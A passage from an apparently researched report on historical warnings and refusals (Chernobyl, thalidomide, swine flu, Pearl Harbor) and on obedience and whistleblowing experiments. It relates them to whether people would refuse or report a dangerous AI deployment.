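The Soviet government had publicly blamed the crew, and the story of a refusal probably spread because it clears two young men who died horribly and blames one unpopular boss instead. Medvedev also describes officials ignoring his own warnings, so he may have been inclined to think the same thing happened in the control room. Arkhipov's story also became simpler and more dramatic, although it was about a refusal that succeeded. Even someone who was there may start to repeat such a story once millions of people have heard it.

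### Why pressing the stop button was dangerous

If Toptunov had refused to continue, the obvious next step would have been to shut the reactor down with the emergency button, but pressing that button probably caused the explosion that night.

Control rods slow a reactor by absorbing neutrons, the particles that keep the nuclear reaction going. In the RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, most rods had a 4.5-metre graphite section hanging below the absorbing part. The graphite kept cooling water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, out of the space left by a withdrawn rod. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite sat in the middle of the 7-metre-high core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it.

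When the rod started down again, the graphite first pushed out the water at the bottom. For about three seconds (1.25 metres at 0.4 metres per second), the reaction could speed up in the lower part of the core, while the absorbing part of the rod was only beginning to enter at the top. This hardly mattered with a few rods, but the emergency button sent nearly all of them down together. The crew had withdrawn them because the reactor had built up xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons.

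A second defect made the surge worse. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so boiling increased the reactor's power, which caused more boiling. Someone pressed the button at 01:23:40, the alarms for excessive power came on three seconds later, and the reactor exploded about four seconds after that.

The Soviet commission could not establish why the crew pressed the emergency shutdown button. Dyatlov said the test was over and they were simply shutting the reactor down. The IAEA's advisers think the control rods were probably decisive, but that nobody may ever know for certain. The institute that designed the reactor calculated that the rods alone could not have damaged the fuel, but the commission did not trust its calculation.

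The commission also thought the emergency system may have been unsafe to use from about 00:30, almost an hour before the test, though it wanted further studies to confirm this. So a refusal after the power drop might only have brought the explosion forward. Dyatlov says the safe method was to lower the rods in groups of four or six, but that no one could have known this at the time.

Medvedev thought the operators probably knew about the effect, or at least should have known, but the commission disagreed. The operating rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods to remain in the core, and the crew had only 8. But the instructions described this limit as a way of keeping the power evenly distributed, and didn't mention that the emergency system depended on it. The control room also had no gauge for the figure. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk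 and took 10 to 15 minutes.

The crew shared some of the blame. The day before, they had kept the reactor running for hours with a calculated margin below 15 rods, and the commission assumed they did so deliberately. Dyatlov replies that the computer had left twelve partly inserted rods out of its calculation. The IAEA's advisers criticized the crew most harshly for changing the test plan on the spot when they could not reach 700 megawatts. Anyone in the room could have objected to the change without knowing anything about graphite, but there is no good evidence that anyone did.

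### The warning from 1983

Late in 1983, engineers starting up the first reactor at Ignalina, in Soviet Lithuania, found that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reaction. Engineers measured the same effect at Chernobyl during the start-up of reactor 4, which later exploded.

The start-up commissions proposed limiting how many rods operators could fully withdraw, and redesigning the rods to remove the water beneath the graphite. The Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the reactor's science, called the effect extremely dangerous. It warned that triggering the emergency system after the reactor was reduced to half power might increase the reaction, and that more analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations.

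In 1984 the chief design organisation told every RBMK station that it intended to let no more than 150 rods be fully withdrawn, and that the others would have to stay at least half a metre inside the core. It never imposed the restriction, and according to the IAEA's advisers, "apparently the matter was forgotten". Many people seem to have believed the dangerous conditions would never arise. Dyatlov says a new rod design was ready by December 1984, but the stations did not get redesigned rods until after the accident.

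The evidence for this warning is much better than the evidence for the control-room quarrel. The commission cites technical documents from before the accident, including the designers' own proposals. Its chairman, Nikolai Shteynberg, told Nuclear Engineering International that the designers had refused to give him the reactor's recorded data. The refusal makes the commission's reconstruction of the last minutes less certain, but it doesn't cast doubt on what engineers had written in 1983 and 1984.

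The warning looks more prominent in hindsight than it was at the time. The commission found that the reactor violated nine articles of the Soviet nuclear safety rules, so the rods were one known problem among many. But engineers had measured this problem and proposed specific remedies, some of them cheap. Within six weeks of the accident, the authorities announced that they would keep almost all the rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core.

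### Leningrad and the internal critics

Another warning came from an accident at the Leningrad station on 30 November 1975, when a fuel channel failed and released radioactive material. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect, but in 1976 a ministry commission asked the designers to check whether the emergency system was adequate. The Kurchatov Institute wanted an additional, faster system, which the stations got only after Chernobyl.

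According to Dyatlov, the minimum number of rods became a rule because of the Leningrad accident. But the staff at Chernobyl never learned what had caused that accident, so they had the rule without the main reason for it. *The Iodine Pit* reports that the Leningrad station, which belonged to a different ministry, also forbade its operators to restore power after it fell unexpectedly to below half. If Chernobyl had had the same rule, Toptunov would have had clear grounds for refusing to restore power.

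Some individuals may also have warned about the design. Dyatlov wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that Ivanov, an employee of the Kurchatov Institute, worked out the true effect of steam several years before the accident, but that the management didn't believe him. He also wrote that another employee, Volkov, was the only person to report the danger, and that the institute quickly got rid of him with an invalidity pension. The Soviet commission confirms that calculations from 1980 and 1985 showed the dangerous steam effect. But Dyatlov gives no date for Volkov's complaint, and the letters from Volkov that the commission cites are from 1 and 9 May 1986. In them, Volkov told the institute's director and then the country's leaders that the design, not the operators, had caused the accident. Writing them took courage, but the accident had already happened. Without better evidence, Volkov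 shouldn't be counted as someone whose warning might have prevented it.

Officials also criticised the design in secret. In a report to the Soviet leadership, Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's response, found fault with the reactor and called for an end to building more of its type, according to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl*. In August 1986, however, the Soviet delegation told the IAEA that the main cause was an extremely improbable combination of violations by the crew, and it didn't mention the fault in the control rods.

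### How to count Chernobyl

The crew did not meet the first of the four conditions for a stop, which is noticing the danger. On present evidence, nobody objected that night, so the accident differs from Challenger, where objections were overruled.

The 1983 warning is harder to classify. Engineers reported the danger, and the designers agreed with them and promised changes, but nobody acted on the warning. Nobody with authority is known to have rejected it, so it wasn't overruled as Thiokol's was. For the operators it was an unheard warning, because they never received the explanation they needed.

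## Warnings that were heeded and warnings that were wrong

Frances Kelsey reviewed new drugs at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and had a power that the Thiokol engineers lacked. A company could not sell its drug while she kept finding its application incomplete.

### Thalidomide

Kelsey started work in August 1960 and received the application for thalidomide, a German sedative, about a month later. She recalls in an oral history for the FDA that her supervisors gave it to her because she was new and they expected no trouble with a sleeping pill. Merrell, the company that wanted to sell it in America, also expected no trouble.

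The law required the manufacturer to show that a drug was safe, but it gave the FDA only sixty days to object. After that, approval was automatic, even if somebody had simply forgotten to respond. Staff got a reminder on the fifty-ninth day, but Kelsey understood that one drug had still been approved by default. If a reviewer called an application incomplete and listed the gaps, the company had to supply more evidence and resubmit. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), the FDA had seven full-time and four part-time staff to review every application in the country.

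Three people reviewed thalidomide, and any of them could delay it. The chemist, who read German, found mistakes in Merrell's translations. The pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorbed the drug very poorly, which might be why it appeared safe. Kelsey, who handled the human studies, had about thirty doctors' reports, many of them closer to testimonials than to science. WETA notes that she thought Merrell hadn't shown the drug was safe, not necessarily that it was unsafe.

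Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had taken thalidomide for some time and developed a painful, possibly irreversible tingling in their arms and feet. She wondered what the drug might do to a fetus exposed for up to nine months if a few months could damage an adult's nerves. Merrell offered to put a warning on the label but would not study the question.

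West Germans were taking a million doses of thalidomide a day in 1960. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* describes how Joseph Murray, a Merrell executive, pressed Kelsey with phone calls, letters and visits. Merrell wanted the drug on sale by Christmas, when sedatives sold best, and then a second Christmas approached. When Kelsey wrote that the company had not been forthright about the nerve damage, Murray thought the letter slightly libellous. In September 1961 Merrell brought its own investigators to a meeting with the FDA, where they criticized the agency until someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. Nobody had the data.

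On 30 November 1961 Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. Kelsey admits she was very surprised. Merrell withdrew its application the following March. Scientific American's *The Devil in the Details, Chapter One* reports that the drug had caused thousands of babies abroad to be born with shortened or missing limbs, damaged hearts and other defects, and that many of them died.

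Kelsey's case is much better evidence than the nuclear ones. Thalidomide went on sale in dozens of other countries, so we know roughly what Kelsey's refusal prevented, whereas nobody can observe the war that Petrov or Arkhipov may have prevented. If Kelsey had let the first sixty days run out, Merrell could have begun selling the drug about a year before the news from Germany.

She also didn't have to predict the harm. Her objections were, as she says, largely theoretical, and she was more worried about nerve damage than about harm in pregnancy. If she had needed to prove the drug dangerous, as the Thiokol engineers felt they had to prove the boosters would fail, she would probably have lost in 1960.

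Even so, the halt did not keep thalidomide from every American patient. Merrell had given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors, some of whom heard that it would soon be on the market and that they didn't need to keep detailed records. Until April 1962, the FDA knew of only thirty or forty of these doctors. It eventually linked ten affected births to Merrell's supplies and at least seven to drugs that the mothers had obtained overseas. Kelsey did not claim that the count was complete. Congress had been arguing over drug reform for years, and it then unanimously passed a stricter law. Companies now had to submit safety evidence before testing a drug on people, and doctors had to obtain the patient's consent.

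A rule that holds back unproven drugs also holds back some good ones. Kelsey became famous for delaying thalidomide, but a reviewer who spends fourteen months questioning a harmless and useful drug doesn't become famous, and the patients who go without it may never learn that it could have helped them.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

In the winter of 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with flu. One left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. Laboratory tests identified a swine flu virus that scientists believed was the same type as the one behind the 1918–1919 pandemic. Few people under fifty would have had any immunity to it. WNYC Studios tells the story with Harvey Fineberg, who later investigated the government's response.

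The government's medical advisers recommended making enough vaccine for the whole population, and in March President Gerald Ford announced that the country would do so. Vaccination began on 1 October. Officials suspended it on 16 December, after more than 40 million Americans, nearly a fifth of the population, had received the vaccine. The virus had infected perhaps 230 soldiers at Fort Dix but never spread beyond the base.

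Officials stopped vaccinating because some recipients were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis and sometimes death. Doctors diagnosed it in more than 500 vaccinated people, around thirty of whom died. Some of the 500 would have developed it without the vaccine. Later estimates put the added risk at about one case for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

Within two weeks of becoming health secretary in January 1977, Joseph Califano had to decide whether to release other flu vaccines that the government had withheld because of the syndrome. He then asked Fineberg and the Harvard historian Richard Neustadt to find out what had gone wrong. They interviewed all the key people, according to Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009). Their book, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), criticised specialists for putting too much confidence in theories based on little evidence,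 and officials for committing to more than they had to at that point. The government had approved production and vaccination together, although they were separate steps.

One adviser, Russell Alexander, had suggested making the vaccine and holding it until a dangerous pandemic was clearly under way. He thought doctors should be conservative about putting foreign material into people, especially into 200 million of them. But he made the suggestion so mildly that colleagues barely remembered it, and those who did knew him as someone who always urged caution. The argument against waiting was that flu can spread faster than health workers can vaccinate.

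The warning was wrong, but acting on it may still have been right. Suppose that in March there was a one-in-fifty chance of a pandemic in which the vaccine would save 50,000 American lives (both numbers are invented). Vaccinating everyone would then have saved 1,000 lives in expectation, while side effects, at the rate seen that autumn, would have killed about 150 people. On these numbers, the programme was worth starting.

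By the end of the summer, nobody had found the virus spreading anywhere, including in the southern hemisphere, which had just had its winter. If that cut the chance of a pandemic to one in a thousand, the expected number of lives saved fell to 50, fewer than the side effects would kill. Officials didn't know about the side effects yet, but they knew the evidence for a pandemic had weakened, and they kept to the original plan.

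*Reflections*, a chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's report, discusses a recommendation from the General Accounting Office, which audited the programme for Congress. The office recommended that when a department has to make a decision with very limited scientific data, it set dates in advance for formally reconsidering that decision. Institutions need a procedure like this for reversing a halt or an emergency measure, because the people who ordered it will seldom want to announce that they were wrong.

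### The radar report at Pearl Harbor

On Sunday 7 December 1941, two American privates, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, were running a mobile radar station at Opana, on the northern tip of Oahu in Hawaii. They should have closed it at seven, but the truck taking them to breakfast was late, so they left it on. At about 7.02 a huge echo appeared, 136 miles (about 220 km) away. Lockard first thought the equipment was faulty. In the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard, Signal Corps, United States Army*, he calls the echo the largest group he had ever seen on the screen.

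They telephoned the information centre at Fort Shafter, where the staff who plotted aircraft had just left. The switchboard operator found a fighter pilot, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, and came back to say it was all right. Lockard asked to speak to Tyler and told him the flight's direction, distance and apparent size. Tyler says in the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler, Air Corps, United States Army* that he thought for a moment and answered, "Well, don't worry about it." Lockard told the Board that he and Elliott had argued "as far as we thought was reasonably safe". The bombing began at 7.55, about 35 minutes after the call, and killed 2,403 Americans.

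Tyler had a reason to think the echo came from bombers flying in from the mainland. A friend had told him that a local radio station played music all night when such flights were coming, so that the bombers could home in on it. He had heard that music on his way to work, according to the National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler*, and the echo was approaching roughly from the direction of San Francisco. A flight of B-17 bombers was due that morning, a National Park Service historian told the Star-Bulletin (2010), so he was partly right.

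Petrov made the same kind of judgement as Tyler when he dismissed the missile alarm in 1983. Both officers relied on what they knew about the situation when faced with an alarming reading from their equipment. Petrov is called a hero because the missiles turned out not to be real. Tyler would have been forgotten if the radar had picked up the B-17s, as he assumed.

The two decisions differ in how much harm a false alarm could have done. Confirming a nonexistent nuclear attack might have helped start a war. Tyler risked only waking a major on a Sunday morning, so he should have passed the report on even if he was fairly sure the planes were friendly. He could also have asked Lockard how many planes the echo might represent. A dozen bombers should not have produced the largest echo an experienced operator had ever seen.

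But the Army had hardly prepared him to do either. It was his second shift, he was the only officer there, and he told the Roberts Commission that he did not know what his duties were. No fighters were standing by. According to Time's *Pearl Harbor Report*, half the anti-aircraft guns had no ammunition at hand because the Ordnance Department did not want it to get dirty. A call from Tyler might have got some guns firing and some pilots into the air sooner, but it would not have stopped the attack.

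The museum writes that every board of inquiry cleared Tyler, which is hard to reconcile with the Army Board's statement, quoted by Time, that "the consequences of his action should be imposed upon him". Tyler later said he did not feel guilty and had done all he could, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kermit A. Tyler dies at 96* (2010).

His superiors had received a much more authoritative warning. On 27 November Washington warned Lieutenant General Walter Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, that "hostile action" was "possible at any moment", but told him not to alarm civilians. A Navy message the same day listed the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo as likely targets. Short ordered the lowest of his three levels of alert, which was meant to prevent sabotage. *Critical Period*, a chapter of the Army Board's report, quotes his reasons: a higher level would have interrupted the training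 of crews needed to ferry aircraft to the Philippines, and nobody objected when he reported his choice to Washington.

Short heeded the warning but prepared for the wrong danger. The Army parked many of the planes close together so they would be easier to guard against saboteurs, but this also made them easier to bomb.

### Telling good warnings from bad ones in advance

The best-known attempt to solve this problem is *Warnings* (2017), by Richard Clarke, who ran counter-terrorism at the White House, and R. P. Eddy. They call an expert whose accurate warning goes unheeded a Cassandra, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Their cases include a hurricane researcher who said that the levees of New Orleans would not withstand a storm like Katrina, and an accountant who detected Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

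Clarke and Eddy derived a "Cassandra Coefficient" from these cases. Clarke told Big Think that it has four headings: the person giving the warning, the decision-maker, the issue and the critics. Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, a review of the book, counts 24 factors, including whether the event has happened before, whether responsibility is spread among many officials and whether the warner has an off-putting personality. Clarke and Eddy offer no formula for combining the factors and leave that to the analyst's judgement.

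Clarke and Eddy derived these criteria from warnings already known to be right. Shelf Awareness' *Warnings* (2017) quotes the book's description of its seven historical cases as "accurate visions of looming disasters", and in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* Clarke says they developed the template "using the past case studies". The cases were therefore selected by outcome, and also because people had ignored the warnings. A reader commenting under Clarke's article objected that someone could forecast economic collapse for every major city on Earth and be right about a few of them, but would deserve no credit.

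A collection of vindicated experts can show what share of correct warnings came from experts with good data, but not what share of mistaken warnings did. To see why the second share matters, suppose that one serious-sounding warning in twenty is correct, and that 80% of the correct ones come from experts with good data. If 40% of the mistaken ones do too, learning that a warning comes from such an expert raises the chance that it is correct from 5% to only about 9.5%. If 80% of the mistaken ones do, the chance stays at 5%.

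Many of the 24 factors also explain why officials ignore a warning, and those reasons have little to do with whether it is true. Officials will dismiss a rude man who predicts something unprecedented whether or not he is right. Other factors seem more useful for judging whether a warning is true. Clarke told MIT News that Cassandras hand over their data and ask other experts to prove them wrong, and people with weak evidence are presumably less willing to do that.

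Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) applied the coefficient to Madoff, one of the book's own successes. The person giving the warning scored high, the decision-makers moderate, and the warning and the critics low, so the reviewer would have given the case fairly low priority. He suspects that Clarke and Eddy would score it differently, and such disagreement is a weakness in a test meant for busy officials. He also found that the book covers failed warnings only briefly. It mentions Y2K and the "population bomb", the prediction of growing famines from the 1970s, but he could not see how its advice would help anyone avoid similar mistakes.

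The method works no better on the cases in this section. The swine flu advisers were proven experts with laboratory evidence and a terrible precedent, and they were wrong. Lockard was a private who had worked with radar for about four months, and he was right to insist on speaking to the officer. Kelsey would not count as a Cassandra because she predicted nothing.

The second half of *Warnings* is a fairer test because it applies the coefficient to dangers that had not yet happened, including pandemics, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence. Covid-19 arrived less than three years after the book was published, but many experts had long expected another pandemic. The other predictions had no deadlines, so nobody can count how many were wrong.

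Neustadt learned a different lesson from swine flu. Alexander had also asked his fellow advisers what information would change their minds. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Neustadt and the historian Ernest May recommended that decision-makers ask this routinely. The answers show which warnings can be checked easily, though not which are true. Merrell could have checked by studying thalidomide in pregnancy, and Tyler by making a phone call.

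### The cost of heeding every warning, or none

In the earlier worked example, people objected to 300 dangerous decisions and to 450 of the 9,000 safe ones. A manager who heeded every objection would prevent 300 disasters but cancel 450 safe projects. This is better than heeding none if a disaster does more than one and a half times as much harm as cancelling a safe project. Disasters that kill people usually do far more harm than that.

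This assumes that people would keep objecting at the same rate. Once any objection is enough to stop a project, people who oppose it for other reasons will also start calling it dangerous. Bayesian Investor, who picks shares for a living, says that thousands of people warn about particular companies to attract attention or manipulate markets, and that he ignores most of them. If objections to safe decisions rose from 450 to 4,500, the policy would stop half of all safe decisions, and a disaster would have to be fifteen times as bad as a cancelled project to justify it.

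False alarms also reduce trust. Neustadt and Fineberg thought that officials in 1976 had paid too little attention to their institutions' long-term credibility, which they would need when a later vaccine really mattered. But a manager who ignores every warning loses future warnings too, because people who expect to be ignored stop speaking up, and someone in Lockard's position may not ask to speak to the officer.

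The harm from a false alarm also depends on how much the decision-maker does in response. Storing a vaccine costs money, but injecting it into 40 million people also made some of them ill. A short delay often does little harm, and it can protect against dangers that the objector hasn't thought of. Kelsey was mainly worried about nerve damage when she kept thalidomide off the market, but the delay also prevented birth defects. If NASA had waited for the ice to melt, as Rockwell wanted, it would have acted on the wrong warning, but the O-rings would also have been warmer.

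## Experiments on who refuses and whom people expect to refuse

Unlike the historical cases, experiments include everyone who went along. In *To defy or not to defy* (2012), the psychologists Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange gave students an unethical task and ways to refuse or report it. They asked other students what they would have done in the same situation.

### A request to mislead fellow students

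*Social Psychology*, a handout for school students (Huckstep, 2015), describes the procedure. At VU University in Amsterdam, a stern, formally dressed researcher asked each student for the names of a few fellow students. He said that he and an Italian colleague were studying sensory deprivation, and that in Rome they had kept six people in complete isolation, unable to see or hear anything. All six had panicked, and some had hallucinated. Two had asked to stop, but the researchers had not let them because stopping might have spoiled the data. He now wanted to repeat the study with students, whose brains might be more sensitive.

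The student had to write a message persuading the people they had just named to take part. It had to sound enthusiastic, include two of the words "exciting", "incredible", "great" and "superb", and leave out the bad effects. The researcher also mentioned that a university committee was still deciding whether to approve the study and wanted to hear from students. He gave the student three minutes alone to think, then led them to a room with a computer, the committee's forms and a mailbox, and left for seven minutes. Anyone who thought the study unethical could put an anonymous complaint in the mailbox. The sensory deprivation study was fictitious.

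Of the 149 students, 114 (76.5%) wrote the message and complained to nobody. Another 21 (14.1%) refused to write it, and 14 (9.4%) reported the study to the committee. But nine of those 14 had also written the message, so 123 students (83%) did what the researcher asked.

The nine who did both could have done more good than the 21 who refused and told nobody. A student who only refused kept a few friends out of the study, but the researcher could ask another student. A complaint might have led the committee to stop the study.

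If the study had been real, the committee would have received fourteen complaints, so a low rate of reporting doesn't mean that nobody reports. If seven people know about a danger and each independently has a 9.4% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.906⁷, or about 50%. With fifty people, it is 99%. The experiment can't show what would have happened next, because the committee had no real decision to make.

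It would also have been hard to predict who would report the study. Bocchiaro and his colleagues found no significant differences between the three groups in gender, church attendance or any of the six personality traits they measured. Students who reported the study tended to have stronger religious faith, but that could easily be chance, because there were only 14 of them and so many traits were tested.

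### What other students predicted

The researchers described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do themselves and what the average student at their university would do.

| | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for the average student | What students did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Report | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

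Only five of the 138 students expected that they would obey. People usually quote that figure, but the middle column, which shows what the students predicted about their peers, matters more here because expecting somebody to stop a dangerous AI deployment is also a prediction about other people. The students thought less well of their peers than of themselves, but they still expected four times as much reporting as there was. If 37.3% of people reported, as the students predicted, the chance that at least one of seven people would report would be 96% instead of 50%.

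Some of the gap comes from the method. *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023), a review of how psychologists study reporting, points out that people who read a scenario can easily tell what the researcher is interested in and risk nothing by giving the admirable answer. The question "What would you do?" also implies that something needs doing. A student in the laboratory had no such cue and faced a stern man who expected a letter in seven minutes.

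These are reasons to distrust the predictions. Someone who hears about a future AI deployment and imagines the staff refusing is in much the same position as the students who read the description.

### Milgram's experiment and the forecasts for it

The Amsterdam experiment was modelled on Stanley Milgram's, published in 1963. Milgram recruited 40 men in New Haven for what he said was a study of memory and learning. The experimenter told each man to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time on a machine with 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts. The other man was an accomplice in the next room and received no shocks. He pounded on the wall at 300 volts and again at 315, and then fell silent. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases to urge him on, the last of which was "You have no other choice, you must go on."

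Before the experiment, Milgram described it to 14 psychology students at Yale and asked how many of 100 Americans would go on to give the strongest shock. Their answers ranged from none to three and averaged 1.2. Of the 40 men tested, 26 (65%) gave the strongest shock, and nobody stopped before 300 volts.

People still make this mistake when they read about the experiment. In *Milgram shock-study imaginal replication* (Mazzocco and Reitler, 2025), 414 adults read a first-person account of it and said where they would have stopped. According to ScienceBlog, they put their own limit at about the seventh switch, or 105 volts, and the average person's at about the twelfth, or 180 volts. Half of them had just read that 65% of the original participants went to the end, but even they could not imagine doing the same.

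The wording probably made refusal look easier than it was. In the scenario in *Basic Instructions for Participants*, the reader grows uncomfortable and objects repeatedly, and then has to say at what voltage they would "disobey and end the study". But other researchers have found the same pattern. In a study that PsyPost (2022) reported, people expected to quit earlier than their peers would. The gap was even larger among those who already knew about Milgram's work, so learning about obedience seems to make people more pessimistic about others.

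Milgram's result has held up fairly well. Researchers can no longer put people under as much stress as Milgram did, so they use a milder version from Burger's *Replicating Milgram* (2009). Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues used this version in *Doubting the power of prestige* (2025) and found obedience close to Milgram's, regardless of where they held the experiment or how they justified it. In an earlier partial replication in Poland, 90% of participants obeyed, according to the British Psychological Society.

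"Obedience" may not be the right word. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reports on a new analysis of Milgram's recordings, which found that the men who kept giving shocks broke the procedure's rules most of the time. Some of them may never have believed the shocks were real, although Scientific American notes that those who obeyed and those who stopped reported similar levels of belief.

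People also responded badly to being ordered about. In *Shock treatment*, researchers restaged the experiment with 14 professional actors, who stayed in character but did not know what was coming. Almost all of them refused to continue once the experimenter said they had no other choice, the phrase most like an order. Those who identified more with the experimenter than with the victim went further. If this is right, people go along because they believe in the project and want it to succeed, and someone who doesn't feel bullied may never reach the point of refusing. But the sample was tiny, and actors playing a part are not ordinary participants.

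### When most people refuse

In other experiments most people refused. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010), in *Defying unjust authority*, told participants to make increasingly hostile comments to another person each time he failed a task. Only 30% followed the orders to the end. The researchers deliberately chose conditions that earlier work had linked with refusal, such as putting the victim close by. The Amsterdam students never had to see anyone suffer, because the harm would come later, to people who weren't in the room.

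Two experiments on nurses had opposite results. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown "Dr Smith" telephone 22 nurses on duty and ask each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The label listed a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, and hospital rules prohibited telephone orders. Twenty-one nurses set out to give the drug, actually a harmless placebo, before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, 31 said they would not have given it.

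In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a similar experiment, and only two of 18 nurses were ready to give the drug as ordered. They had changed several conditions at once. Hofling's nurses had to judge an unfamiliar drug on their own, whereas these nurses were told to give Valium, which they knew well enough to recognise an overdose without relying on the label. They also knew the name of the doctor who gave the order and could talk to colleagues before acting.

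Rank and Jacobson made all these changes at once, so nobody can tell which mattered most. Knowing the doctor might even have made the nurses more willing to obey. Nurses may also have become more assertive in the eleven years between the studies, and both samples were small. Still, both results fit reasonably well with the idea that people refuse more often when they understand the danger themselves and can check their doubts with someone else.

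### The effect of other people's refusals

*On the dynamics of disobedience* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017) directly tested the effect of having other people present. This larger experiment used almost the same request with 600 students at the University of Palermo, divided equally between six conditions. The researcher was even more blatant this time, saying that he would put his career ahead of a person's safety. He had already paid the students, and they knew they could leave and keep the money.

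In the basic version, 21% refused. In a group that only read a description, 86% said they would. The other conditions each changed one thing:

| Condition | Refused |
|---|---|
| The student faced the request alone | 21% |
| The student heard that others had refused | 26% |
| The student had just turned down another unethical request | 42% |
| The student would also have to attend long meetings | 59% |
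| Two other students refused in the same room | 76% |

Seeing two people refuse had by far the largest effect. One participant admitted that they would have written the message if the two women had not objected. Milgram had also found that 90% of participants refused when others refused in front of them, whereas 92% went along to the end when somebody else gave the shocks.

The calculation about seven people is therefore too optimistic, as the one about three officers was, because people in the same room don't decide independently. Even if the average rate of objection were the same, there would be more occasions when nobody objects, as when the Challenger teleconference resumed after Thiokol's caucus. The first objection in a group probably matters much more than the second, because it changes what everyone else thinks is normal.

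The group of students who only heard about a refusal is the closest these experiments come to testing the effect of stories like Petrov's. The researcher told them that some people had refused, including the student just before them, and a note on the computer screen repeated it. This made little difference. The gap between 21% and 26% could easily be due to chance, although with 100 students in each group the true effect could be anything from a fall of 7 percentage points to a rise of 17. A story about an anonymous student turning down a writing task is also much less inspiring than Petrov's. Still, the result gives no reason to think that people who hear about a refusal will refuse too.

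People who refuse are not always acting on principle. One of the students who faced extra meetings thought the sensory deprivation research was useful and valuable, but refused because he or she didn't want to go to the meetings. Some people who have to carry out a dangerous step will likewise refuse only because it would be tiresome, and the same self-interest would push them to go ahead if the step would make them rich.

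Nobody in Palermo sabotaged the task. All the students who agreed to write used the enthusiastic language they had been given, and none added a warning. Personality mattered slightly more than in Amsterdam. Students who refused scored lower on a scale of authoritarian attitudes than those who agreed, but the two groups' scores overlapped so much that the scale would be of little use for choosing people who will refuse.

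### What makes people report

The Amsterdam figure of 9.4% is low even for a laboratory experiment. In three other experiments that Fischer and Gollwitzer compare, between 31.5% and 37.5% of the people who could report wrongdoing did so.

In one of these studies, from 1991, a researcher asked students to give answers that fitted his hypothesis, which amounts to faking data. When asked in a later questionnaire whether anyone had requested something objectionable, 31.5% described what he had done. Reporting was easier for them than for the Amsterdam students because they only had to answer truthfully, while the Amsterdam students had to remember the committee, pick up a form and decide to complain without being asked. The studies differ in many other ways, but an organisation will probably learn more by asking each person directly than by putting up a mailbox.

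The other two experiments were games played for money. In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017), a manager could enrich the firm at the expense of other players who represented the public. Employees could report this, but reporting cost them money and didn't repay the public. A third of them reported anyway. More did so when they received a reward, while the prospect of other people judging them could encourage or discourage reporting.

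*Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017) describes another laboratory game, played for small sums of money. When protection was easy to get, participants made more truthful reports but also more false ones. The false reports gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, which made wrongdoers less afraid of getting caught. A manager who heeds every objection faces the same problem.

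In the experiment described in *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), almost nobody reported wrongdoing when the punishment for it was mild and hesitant. Apparently, people don't use a reporting channel that they expect to achieve nothing.

### Clear wrongs and uncertain dangers

Most of these participants were students, who had known the person in authority for a few minutes and would never need to see him again. They risked a little embarrassment, while an engineer may be risking a career, which ought to make refusal rarer outside the laboratory. But the harm participants were helping to cause was modest, and someone who believes a launch will kill seven people has a much stronger reason to object. Professionals also have a duty to speak up, and they have months to think rather than the ten minutes the Amsterdam students had.

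The wrongdoing was also more obvious in the Amsterdam experiment than at Thiokol. The researcher told the students that his study had terrified people and that he meant to conceal this. They didn't need to work out whether something was wrong, so the experiment starts at the second of the four conditions for a stop, after the danger has been noticed. The Thiokol engineers were unsure that the boosters would fail, and their managers were not obviously acting immorally by disagreeing.

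Uncertainty could raise or lower the rate of objection. Someone who is unsure has a respectable excuse for saying nothing, and may worry about looking foolish if the danger turns out to be imaginary. But it is less awkward to say "I don't think the seal will hold" than "what you are doing is wrong", particularly for an engineer whose job is to say such things. So we can't use 9.4% and 14.1% to estimate how many people at an AI company would report or refuse a dangerous deployment. The size of the error in the predictions is more useful, and it recurs among the Yale students, the nurses, and the students in Amsterdam and Palermo.

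### Experiments on near misses

People also have to judge how risky the next attempt is after a narrow escape. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested whether people count near misses as successes, as the airline safety researchers feared they would. They defined near misses more narrowly than this report has so far, as events in which chance helped to prevent a failure.

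In their first study, participants rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Both students and people who worked for NASA rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure. This resembles the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found in judgements of a surgeon's decision, but here the participants could see that the manager had been lucky and still gave him credit.

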